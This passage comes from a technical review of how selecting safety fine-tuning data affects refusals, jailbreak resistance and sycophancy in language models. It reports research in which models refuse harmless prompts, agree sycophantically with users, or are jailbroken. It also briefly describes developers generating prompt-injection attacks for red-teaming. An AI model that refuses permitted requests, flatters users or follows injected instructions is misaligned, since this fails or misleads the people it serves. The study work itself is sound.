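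He, Xia and Henderson had already looked for the benign examples that do this damage in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (2024). In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether gradient size could identify them. They took Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and measured each example's gradient on the chat model before training. They then trained the model on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows attack success rates.

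| Training data | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

All three subsets made the models less safe, but the moderate-gradient examples did much less damage. The model trained on the examples with the largest gradients was also closer to the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. Bach and colleagues suggest that high-gradient examples undo some of the changes made by safety training.

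Their full method selects examples during training, in each batch:

1. It computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean. About 68% remain.
2. It computes the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. It finds the median size and trains on the examples closest to it, which by default make up 20% of the batch.

The team used this method to train three models on four tasks in a row: Dolly, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with randomly selected examples and 10.2% with examples that had moderate gradients. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, selection also reduced forgetting of earlier tasks, and the worst drop between stages was 5.6 points instead of 32.5. The method requires 51% more computation.

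Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still. It lowered the attack success rate to 8.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 6% to 3% on Qwen3-4B. But task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate gradients, so choosing examples with median gradients is a compromise between safety and learning the task.

The high-gradient examples in Dolly were ordinary and harmless, and most had very short answers, as in classification questions. Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 55 in the moderate group and 202 in the group with the smallest gradients. A chat model tends to write longer replies, so a one-word answer has a high loss. Selecting by gradient therefore also selects by length, and some of the effect could come from training the model to give short answers. The method may make less difference for a dataset with uniformly long answers.

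Limiting the size of the updates helped only a little. When Bach and colleagues capped the gradients but kept all the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 31.2%. A penalty on KL divergence from the chat model, which should directly limit drift, lowered it to 33.5%. The choice of examples had a larger effect than either constraint.

### SEAL and ForgetFilter

If a task dataset also contains harmful examples, a developer can compare its examples with known safe data. SEAL (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for each task example. The full version trains one copy of the model on both safe and task data, and another on task data alone. An example that the first copy fits worse than the second probably conflicts with the safe data, so SEAL lowers its weight. The experiments mostly used a version that omits the second copy to save compute and lowers the weights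 of examples on which the first copy has a high loss.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. They kept the highest-weighted 80% of the examples, which is about the share of ordinary ones. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses to harmful prompts with those of a model trained on all the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 chose the responses of the model trained on SEAL's selection 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on a random 80% of the data.

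SEAL's safety advantage over random selection disappeared when both methods kept much less of the data. On another model, Merlinite-7B, training on a random 20% improved safety by 15.2 points over training on everything. Training on the 20% that SEAL ranked highest improved it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which smaller model had learned the weights. SEAL did slightly better than random selection on the ordinary task. Learning the weights took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for fine-tuning.

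Shen and colleagues also tried SEAL on a harmless dataset, where it made little difference. On one set of harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained on SEAL's selection 52.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% for random selection. SEAL seems most useful for finding plainly unsafe examples, which a judge might also catch.

ForgetFilter, from Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, uses forgetting itself to find unsafe examples. A model first trains on the mixed task data and then on safe examples. For each task example, the program compares the model's output with the reference response before and after the safe training:

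forgetting rate = similarity before − similarity after

Zhao and colleagues measure similarity by the overlap in individual words. LLaMA-7B forgot biased, toxic and harmful examples much faster than ordinary ones, so their method removes the examples with high forgetting rates and trains on the rest. They report toxicity scores 75% lower than with no safety measures.

Forgetting rates do not always differ between kinds of examples. A version of GPT-2 with about 330 million parameters forgot all kinds at a similar rate. In LLaMA-7B, the difference in rates disappeared when the safe examples dealt with a different kind of harm from the task data. A developer therefore needs safe data that covers the harms hidden in the task data.

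Filtering before training has an advantage over repairing the model afterwards. Safety training after task training removed most of the unsafe behaviour, but it also made the model forget some of what it had learned from the task. When Zhao and colleagues alternated unsafe and safe training, the model quickly relearned unsafe behaviour that it had seemed to forget.

### Why hard examples help in one dataset and hurt in another

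Bach and colleagues found that large gradients in task data are associated with a loss of safety, which seems to conflict with the case for failure-rate scoring. Developers selecting safety data look for prompts that the model gets wrong, and these usually have large gradients.

The size of a gradient indicates how strongly an example changes the model, but safety also depends on the direction of the change. If training takes a small step on one example, then

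change in safety loss ≈ −(step size) × (safety gradient · example's gradient)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the safety loss falls, so the model becomes safer; if the product is negative, the safety loss rises. The size of the change is proportional to the length of the example's gradient. In Dolly, the high-gradient examples had gradients about 12 times as long as the low-gradient ones, so at the same angle they would raise or lower the safety loss about 12 times as much.

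If a model often complies with a disguised request for a phishing email, a training example that refuses the request has a large gradient, and training on it makes refusal more likely. A question from the Dolly dataset with a one-word answer may have an equally large gradient, but training on it moves the model away from the careful replies it learned as a chat assistant. Large gradients are therefore desirable in safety data with correct responses, but a warning sign in task data and in safety data with wrong responses, such as many of those in BeaverTails.

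Bach and colleagues looked for this difference in direction by comparing the gradients with the direction from the chat model back to the pretrained one, using the parameters that chat training had changed most. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients tended to point back towards the pretrained model, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no such pattern in the middle layers. The evidence is modest, and the parts of the final layer that showed the pattern differed between the two models.

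A developer who selects safety data by gradient size alone would therefore miss the most important information. DataRx partly avoids this because its score takes the reference response into account.

### The case for keeping solved prompts

Dropping a solved prompt has little effect on the first update, but it may matter more later, because every update changes parameters that the model also uses for other prompts. If training on failed prompts weakens the model's behaviour on solved ones, only training on the solved prompts would directly correct this.

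The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning supports keeping them, at least if the reference responses come from the model's own rollouts. The average loss on responses drawn from the starting model is

average loss = KL divergence from the starting model + a constant

The constant depends only on the starting model. At first, the KL divergence and the average gradient are both zero, so these examples seem useless. But once other examples have changed the model, the gradient points back towards its original behaviour. Solved prompts with the model's own responses therefore work like a KL penalty on those prompts, although a single response per prompt gives only a noisy version of it. Solved prompts with another model's responses don't have this effect.

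Replay means adding earlier or already-learned examples to new training. Fang and colleagues tested it during task training, where the danger to existing behaviour is greater. A chat model's original safety data is rarely public, so they had each model write its own by generating safety-related questions and answering them. They then filtered out duplicates, irrelevant questions, and text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable. A judge identified the unsafe answers, which they replaced with corrected ones.

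Fang and colleagues call a question easy if the model answered it safely and difficult if it did not. They used equal numbers of each when there were enough difficult questions, and safety examples made up 10% of the training data. The table shows the share of responses that were harmful, averaged over five tasks and four safety tests.

| Safety examples added to the task data | Llama3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
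| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| All questions, with unsafe answers left in | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Easy questions only | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Easy questions and corrected difficult ones | 0.58% | 0.50% |

The third row shows the effect of replaying solved prompts alone, although one safe answer is weak evidence that a prompt is solved. This gave nearly all of the benefit on OLMo2, which was already very safe. On Llama3, it removed only about a fifth of the harmful responses, and adding corrected failures removed most of the rest. The corrected failures also taught Llama3 new safe behaviour, since it ended up safer than it was before task training. No run used corrected failures alone, so the table doesn't show whether the solved prompts were still useful once the corrected failures were included.

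Replaying more safety examples did not always preserve safety better. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama3 on grade-school mathematics, raising the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% increased harmful responses to WildJailbreak prompts from 0.9% to 8.1%. Their theory predicts the opposite, because its upper bound on the loss of safety shrinks as the share grows. They suggest that a large amount of synthetic data adds noise. Accuracy on the tasks mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on a test of pronoun resolution.

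Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, keep every example but give more weight to the easy ones. Each example's weight is

weight = e^(−loss / median loss)

The method computes each example's loss once, using the model before fine-tuning. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, one with half the median loss gets 0.61, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. This weighting is nearly the reverse of choosing the prompts that a model fails on most.

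They fine-tuned two small models on 395,000 mathematics examples. The table shows accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP).

| Model and training | GSM8K | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 24.5% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 63.4% | 45.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, weighted | 62.6% | 49.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 26.0% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
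| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 67.0% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weighted | 65.6% | 51.9% | 36.0% |

The weighted models learned nearly as much mathematics and kept most of their programming ability. Sanyal and colleagues did not test safety, and they measured general abilities rather than behaviour on the easy examples. Their result is therefore most relevant to the claim that pruning protects general ability, which it complicates. Dropping solved prompts reduces the number of updates, but the remaining examples are harder and may each move the model further, so the total drift could be smaller or larger.

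### A small set of solved prompts

Some prompts that the model already handles correctly probably need more protection from forgetting than others. Zhao and colleagues found that models forgot examples fastest when later training contradicted them. If the remaining safety data consists of refusals, it reinforces the model's existing refusals, so the model should forget those slowly. Similarly, Toneva and colleagues found that training on hard images largely preserved accuracy on easy ones.

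Models more easily stop answering harmless prompts that they answered before training. When Gupta and colleagues trained models only on harmful prompts and refusals, the models refused most harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. They refused fewer when the training set also contained similar harmless prompts with answers. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a model can lose good behaviour because the training set omits it.

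A reasonable compromise is to train mainly on failed prompts and keep a small, varied sample of solved ones, paired with the model's own responses. The sample should favour prompts whose correct response differs from what most of the training set teaches. In Gupta and colleagues' pool of harmful prompts, a developer who dropped every solved prompt would train on the 2,388 usable ones and leave out 52% of the pool. Adding 250 solved prompts would still leave out 47%. The developer would also need harmless prompts from elsewhere.

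GR-SAP comes closest to testing this compromise, but it uses replay to protect safety during task training. None of these studies varies the share of solved prompts within safety training itself, so they don't show how many a developer should keep. The 10% that worked for GR-SAP is the share of a mathematics or question-answering dataset made up of safety examples of any kind, so it may not carry over to solved prompts in safety training.

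A developer can at least check whether the model is forgetting solved behaviour by holding another 250 solved prompts out of training and sampling one response to each from the trained model. One response per prompt is enough because the aim is to estimate the average failure rate, not to score each prompt. If that rate had risen to 5%, about 12 of the 250 responses would be failures. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would wrongly flag fewer than one response on average, so the rise would be easy to see. The developer could then return more solved prompts to the training set.

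## How selection changes refusals and other behaviour

Selection can also teach a model things the developer never intended, because the selected examples rarely show the same mix of behaviour as the original pool.

Suppose a developer keeps the hardest 1,000 of 10,000 examples to save compute, and refusals make up 20% of the full pool but 45% of the examples kept.

| | In the pool | In the hardest tenth | Chance of being kept |
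|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Other responses | 8,000 | 550 | 6.9% |

A refusal is 3.3 times as likely to survive as any other example. The balance between refusing and answering is therefore the same as if the developer had trained on the whole pool and counted each refusal 3.3 times. In general, training minimises

loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Nℓ_N

where ℓ is the loss on each example and the weights w add up to 1. Training on the whole pool gives every example a weight of 1/N. Selection sets most weights to zero and raises the rest, so it changes the objective just as duplicates do.

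Many training programs average the loss over tokens instead of examples, which gives short refusals less weight. Even so, if refusals average 50 tokens and other responses 250, the refusals' share of the tokens nearly triples, from 4.8% to 14.1%. The developer could avoid the shift by taking the hardest tenth of each group separately, which would give 200 refusals and 800 other responses.

### An early warning about too many safety examples

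In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can be very sensitive to the number of refusals in its data. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions and trained three early open models on each mixture. Responses became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. Scores on general benchmarks did not clearly fall.

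With 2,000 safety examples, however, LLaMA 7B responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. It could refuse questions like "How can I kill weeds?" Safety examples made up only 9% of that mixture, so the filter in the example above changes the share of refusals by far more than this experiment did. But these models had no earlier safety training, so a current chat model may react differently to the same data.

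Models also complied with harmful instructions more often when their safety training data phrased harmful requests as questions rather than instructions. A selection rule that happened to favour questions could therefore weaken safety without changing the number of refusals in the data.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in newer models. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but rejected over 20% of harmless ones that looked harmful. In a smaller Qwen model, over-refusal appeared early in fine-tuning, though only three prompts were tracked. This suggests that training on fewer examples won't reliably prevent over-refusal.

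### One model and one budget, with different selection rules

Bianchi and colleagues changed the number of safety examples on purpose. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, studied what happens when a developer selects for something else. They started from a pool of about 300,000 examples covering general instructions, mathematics, code and safety, and fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B chat model on 10% of its tokens. Only the rule for choosing the examples differed between runs:

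- Loss selection kept the examples on which the current model had a high loss.
- Quality selection kept those that scored highest for qualities such as clarity and completeness.
- Diversity selection spread its choices across different regions of an embedding space.

The table shows averages over three runs. In a sycophancy error, the model goes along with a false premise or a leading opinion. The last row shows a method that Zeng and colleagues propose as a remedy.

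| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7 | 184 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5 | 202 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8 | 207 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4 | 189 |
| Attribute-matched | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2 | 190 |

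The models trained with quality selection and loss selection differ by only 0.8 points in task score but by 8.2 points in how often they refuse harmful requests. A developer who compared only task scores would miss this difference. Quality selection increased refusals of harmful requests by 3.9 points and of harmless requests by 4.8 points. Loss selection made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

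Zeng and colleagues attribute these hidden differences to the direction of the updates. Two selections can improve task performance equally while their average gradients differ in a direction that affects refusals.

They also measured which kinds of response each rule over-represented. The table shows how much more common each trait was in the selected data than in the pool.

| Trait | Loss | Quality | Diversity | Attribute-matched |
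|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | +42% | +68% | +7% | +12% |
| Refusal markers | +25% | +47% | +3% | +5% |
| Hedging | +18% | +9% | +5% | +3% |
| Agreement with the user's premise | +31% | +22% | +6% | +4% |

The trained models mostly behaved as their selected data would suggest. Quality selection favoured long answers and refusals, and the model trained on that data wrote more and refused more. Loss selection favoured agreement with the user, and the model trained on that data was the most sycophantic.

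Loss selection also favoured refusals, but the model trained on its data refused fewer harmful requests. This undercuts the claim by Zeng and colleagues that the selected data predicts the direction of the change. High loss may pick out wrong examples, both refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones, and training on these would produce this pattern. The refusal label can't be used to test this, because it records how a response is worded, not whether refusing was right.

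### Smaller budgets and a penalty for drift

The selection rule matters more when the selected share is smaller, because a subset nearly as large as the pool has to resemble it. Zeng and colleagues combined eight measures of behaviour into one drift score. For loss selection, the score was 0.57 with 1% of the pool, 0.42 with 10% and 0.29 with 25%. Quality selection followed the same pattern. This is a concern for safety data because the selections are often very small. For example, 2,400 examples would be less than 1% of WildJailbreak.

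Their remedy adds a penalty to whatever score the developer already uses:

total = sum of example scores + coverage bonus − ρ × (distance between the subset's and the pool's average attributes)²

The attributes are traits like those in the table above, and ρ sets the weight given to the match. A greedy program picks one example at a time and lowers the score of any candidate whose traits are already over-represented. Adding the penalty to quality selection cut the drift score from 0.36 to 0.13 and lowered the task score by 0.2 points. Balancing topics alone reduced drift only to 0.29, so a subset can cover the right subjects and still teach the model a different style.

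The penalty uses the pool as the standard, but a safety pool's refusal rate, such as 20%, is not necessarily right. If the pool contains too many needless refusals, a matched subset will preserve them. The penalty can protect only traits that the developer has labelled.

Zeng and colleagues report the variation between runs only for the task score, so it's hard to tell which behavioural differences are larger than chance. By their definition, the drift score measures each change in units of the variation between runs. A score of 0.36 for quality selection would imply that the rate of refusing harmless requests, which averages 9.6%, has a standard deviation of at least 13 points. That is implausible, so they probably calculated the score in some other way. I trust the ranking of the methods more than the size of the scores. The experiment also used one 8-billion-parameter model and a general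 pool, and a pool of only safety data could behave differently.

### Selecting failures on both sides

Selecting examples to match the pool keeps the mix of behaviour the same. A developer who wants to improve that mix can apply the failure criterion to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

| | Model usually refuses | Model usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Solved, so drop | Failed, so keep with a safe response |
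| Harmless prompt | Failed, so keep with a helpful answer | Solved, so drop |

The small sample of solved prompts that protects against forgetting would come on top of this.

Most failure scoring covers only harmful prompts. Gupta and colleagues found that the hardest harmful prompts led to more over-refusal than random ones, but they filtered the harmless prompts much more loosely. They sampled four responses to each harmless prompt and kept the prompt if the model answered at least once. This removed the prompts that the model refused all four times, which are the worst cases of over-refusal, and kept those it always answered.

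The 8B model refused harmless prompts in 17.5% of rollouts, and it refused about 9% of the prompts all four times. Those prompts account for roughly half of all the refusals, so the model refused the remaining prompts only about 9% of the time. The training set therefore paired harmful prompts that the model often failed on with harmless ones that it mostly handled already. The model's own answers to solved prompts have almost no average gradient at first, so the harmless half could counteract over-refusal only after it had begun. This may explain part of the over-refusal in the Hard-Mixed arm, although no one has rerun the experiment with hard prompts in both halves.

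Two-sided selection needs extra work when a model refuses a harmless prompt every time, because none of its own responses can serve as the reference and another model or a person has to write one. Selection also concentrates labelling errors among the selected prompts labelled harmless, because the model will usually refuse a harmful prompt that has been mislabelled. That prompt would then enter training with a helpful answer.

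### Finding harmless prompts that models refuse

Ordinary harmless prompts rarely trip up a chat model, so two teams built pipelines to produce harder ones.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and another to judge whether they were safe. A group of models then tried to answer each prompt, and the pipeline kept the prompt only if at least one model refused and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. This produced about 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories. On average, a fixed set of models refused 40% of the FalseReject prompts, compared with 12% for XSTest and 6% for OR-Bench, a much larger synthetic set.

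FalseReject tested its data by training pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of its own. Adding these 1,300 examples raised the share of acceptable responses to a hard subset of OR-Bench from 44.6% to 64.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.3% to 77.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Safety scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The gains were larger on FalseReject's own test prompts, but those prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data.

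This shows that the dataset helps, but not that selecting refused prompts is the reason, because no run used the same number of easy harmless prompts with responses in the same style. The filter also keeps a prompt if any model in the group refuses it, so it will keep prompts that the target model already answers.

Adding 1,300 such examples to reasoning data raised Llama-3-8B's safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17% to 100%. The added prompts were all meant to be harmless, so the model must have learned caution from the responses, which separate safe readings of a request from unsafe ones, explain the safe reading, and warn about the unsafe ones.

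In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses. Their program has GPT-4o rewrite a starting prompt in several ways, for instance by adding alarming words, a suspicious context or extreme emotion. It discards rewrites that GPT-4o judges unsafe. It scores the rest by how strongly Llama refuses them and how confident Llama is in its response, then combines pieces of the best ones and repeats the process.

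Researchers trained the same Llama model on harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Core, either alone or with harmless prompts from different sources. The table shows the share of prompts each resulting model refused. JailbreakV contains jailbreaks, so a high figure is better. The other two sets contain harmless prompts, so a low figure is better.

| Training data | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest |
|---|---|---|---|
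| None | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| Harmful prompts only | 81% | 47% | 45% |
| With OR-Bench prompts | 70% | 10% | 14% |
| With PHTest prompts | 71% | 9% | 11% |
| With EvoRefuse prompts | 74% | 6% | 8% |

Adding harmless prompts of any kind removed most of the over-refusal. The EvoRefuse prompts removed a little more and kept more of the protection against jailbreaks. A general shift towards answering would not produce both results. The untrained model refused only 5% of OR-Bench prompts and 8% of PHTest prompts, but 65% of a test set made with EvoRefuse. Comparing training on these sets is therefore the closest available comparison between easy and hard harmless prompts, and the hard ones gave better results.

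The advantage is small, though. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the gap between 6% and 9% is about eight prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the EvoRefuse model refused slightly less often than the others (96%, compared with 97% and 98%). Wu and colleagues also made their harmless prompts from TRIDENT-Core, the source of the harmful training data, so the prompts may have worked better because they were similar to the harmful ones rather than because the model refused them.

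### Similar prompts and the ratio between the two sides

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied similarity directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A harmful training prompt contains much harmless wording, and a model trained to refuse the prompt can learn to refuse that wording too. The researchers had GPT-4o change only the harmful part of each harmful prompt. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally.

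A Llama 3 model without safety guardrails, when trained on the harmful prompts alone, refused 100% of the close but harmless versions of those prompts. It also refused 96% of looser versions that dropped many of the details. When harmless data, presumably general instructions, received 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the close versions.

Xue and colleagues then compared 248 of these matched harmless examples with about 22,000 general ones. The model trained with the general examples refused 99.9% of a hard OR-Bench set and 96% of grade-school mathematics problems. The model trained with the matched examples refused 59% and 1%, respectively. However, attacks using one set of harmful prompts succeeded against it 8% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the other model. The researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords, so some attacks counted as successful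 may have produced safe answers without those keywords.

So a few well-chosen harmless examples can do more than a large number of unrelated ones, which makes the ratio of harmful to harmless examples hard to interpret by itself. Wang and colleagues tried adding 100, 500 and 915 harmless variants to the 1,000 harmful prompts in STAR-1. Adding all 915, nearly one per harmful prompt, produced the gain in answered requests and the loss of safety described earlier. Less is Safer and the mixed arms in Gupta and colleagues' experiments used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. None of these experiments varied the ratio separately from the difficulty of the harmless prompts, so equal numbers are a reasonable starting point but have not been shown to be best.

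Selecting prompts the model fails on doesn't determine the best ratio of harmful to harmless prompts either. If the model sometimes fails on 2,388 of 5,000 harmful prompts and sometimes refuses 1,000 of 5,000 harmless ones, keeping every failure gives a training set in which about 70% of the prompts are harmful. A developer would have to train on this mixture, measure both kinds of error on held-out prompts, and adjust the proportions.

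Kim and Kim repeated their comparison with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, models trained only on explanations of the harm refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on stock refusals, whether or not those refusals came with explanations.

### When a refusal is not the best answer

Two-sided selection assumes that every prompt calls for either a refusal or an answer, but some call for something in between, such as a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details.

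*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in this way. The paper gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused the more bluntly worded prompt and fully answered the other. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

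The newer method judges the response. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer within the safety rules, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, it then receives

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. These invented scores show how four responses to a borderline request might compare:

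| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe from the model trained with this method, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the first model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. Automatic grading showed that the first model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, although its failures tended to be less severe.

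For data selection, this means that a refusal no longer shows that a prompt is solved. If a model gives 64 bare refusals to the borderline request above, its failure rate is zero and a conventional filter drops the prompt. But its average reward is only 0.1, and a response worth 0.7 is possible. A better score would be

room for improvement = reward of the best available response − average reward of the rollouts

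which is 0.6 here. Subtracting from the best available response matters because some requests should still get a refusal. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the best response might be worth 0.5, and a model that averages 0.45 has little left to learn. No one has tested this score for selecting safety data.

The same change affects filters that discard prompts during reinforcement learning. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are bare refusals with a reward of 0.1 and one is a general explanation with a reward of 0.7. A judge that checks only for harm gives all eight the same reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. With the graded reward, the explanation gets an advantage of 2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38, so the model learns to explain more often.

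DataRx would work against this goal because it favours blunt refusals over warnings. Keyword searches have a similar problem. They would count GPT-5's printed reply about the pyrotechnic material as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though it then offers several kinds of legitimate help.

The definition of failure can change how many prompts are selected. On FalseReject's test prompts, Llama-3.1-405B complied with 56% of requests, but 75% of its responses were acceptable when safe partial answers also counted. A developer selecting the prompts the model failed would keep about 44% of them if only full compliance counted as success, and about 25% if safe partial answers counted too. If the policy changes to allow partial answers, the developer has to judge the saved rollouts again before reusing the old list of solved prompts.

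## How selection is done in practice and what it costs

Developers who publish their training recipes remove safety examples mainly because a response is unsafe or badly formed. They also filter by difficulty, mostly in reinforcement learning. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Ai2, a non-profit research institute, have described such filters for recent models. They rarely report how training on the filtered safety data compares with training on unfiltered or randomly chosen data.

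### Filters that developers describe

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA collected harmful prompts from four public datasets, balanced them with safe ones, and used a classifier to remove unsafe responses. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the process for the next model in the series. NVIDIA first assigned each prompt a type of response, such as a refusal with a brief explanation or an answer to only the harmless part of the request. A model then wrote a response of that type, and a classifier again removed unsafe ones. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues used a reasoning model with access to the written safety policy to remove examples with unsafe answers before supervised fine-tuning. Their controlled experiment compares two training methods, so it doesn't show how much this filter contributed.

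These filters check one response at a time, so they leave in repeated prompts and prompts the model already handles well. The amount of safety data also varies widely. NVIDIA used about 45,000 English safety examples for Nemotron 3 Super, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 4,000 safety examples from the Nano data. The paper gives no rule for choosing them.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 reused the safety prompts from its earlier Tülu 3 models and had DeepSeek-R1 write new reasoning and answers. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the 7B reasoning model are safety examples, and 41,100 of those come from WildJailbreak. Ai2 removed examples with faults such as unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition. It also tested the safety data as a whole by adding it to a base mixture of 100,000 examples. The average score on nine benchmarks rose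 from 39.2 to 40.9, but none of the nine measures safety, and the test doesn't show which safety examples were useful.

NVIDIA translated the 45,000 English safety examples for the largest model in its series into six languages. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it then translated each result back into English and removed those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. This cut 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. NVIDIA kept about 15,000 per language, so the final set of 135,000 averages two translations per English example. A duplicate filter that compared meaning across languages could delete many of these translations, even though they extend safety training to new languages. A translation that reverses the meaning of the original could also pass the similarity check, with a score well above 0.8.

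To choose tasks for reinforcement learning, NVIDIA measured how often its fine-tuned models already succeeded at each one. It dropped tasks that Nemotron 3 Nano always solved and prompts that Nemotron 3 Super consistently got right. Super's tasks included sets on over-refusal and jailbreaks, so NVIDIA was removing solved safety prompts from a production model's training. Its description doesn't compare this with keeping them. NVIDIA did compare an easy-to-hard ordering of Nano's tasks with random sampling, which favoured easier tasks. But that experiment tested the order of tasks, not the removal of solved ones, and the tasks listed for Nano don't include safety.

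Ai2 used a stricter cutoff in reinforcement learning for its 7B reasoning model. It sampled eight responses to each prompt and removed the prompt if more than 62.5% were correct (at least six of the eight). This may suit mathematics, but applied to safety data, the rule would have a 68% chance of removing a prompt to which the model gives a harmful response 25% of the time. Ai2 did not face this problem because its reinforcement learning data has no safety category.

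Developers can also create prompts that their models fail on by red-teaming, or attacking, those models. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA repeatedly rewrote jailbreaks to attack an early version of the model and kept the rewrites with high success rates. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA generated prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a tool returns to the model. One model rewrote each instruction until a second model followed it, and NVIDIA kept only the successful attacks. But the second model was the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, so Ultra may already have resisted many of these attacks.

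### What failure-rate scoring costs

Gupta and colleagues generated 64 responses for each of 5,000 prompts and ran three judges on every response, for a total of 320,000 responses and 960,000 judgements. When they measured the 8B model, its Hard arm had trained on 1,194 of the prompts. This averages 268 responses and 804 judgements for each prompt used in training.

A rough estimate shows how this compares with the cost of training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating or reading it. Suppose that the judges are as large as the target model, that all responses are equally long, and that one model generating or reading one response costs one unit. Then

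scoring = 320,000 × (1 + 3) = 1,280,000 units

one pass over all 5,000 examples = 5,000 × 3 = 15,000 units

one pass over 1,194 examples = 1,194 × 3 ≈ 3,600 units

Scoring takes as much compute as 85 passes over the whole pool. Training on the selected examples saves about 11,400 units of compute per pass, so it would take 112 passes to save as much compute as scoring uses, or 56 training runs of two passes each.

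Scoring never saves compute compared with using a random subset of the same size, because training on either subset takes the same amount. Scoring is therefore worthwhile only if the selected examples produce a better model. Even if a random subset had to be twice as large to match them, the extra examples would add only 3,600 units of compute per pass.

The estimate probably understates the compute needed for scoring, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does. In Ai2's reinforcement learning, generation took about 14 times as much compute as training for the 7B model and 5 times as much for the 32B model. Counting operations alone would put generation at about a third of training. The difference should be smaller for short refusals, since the responses in Ai2's runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

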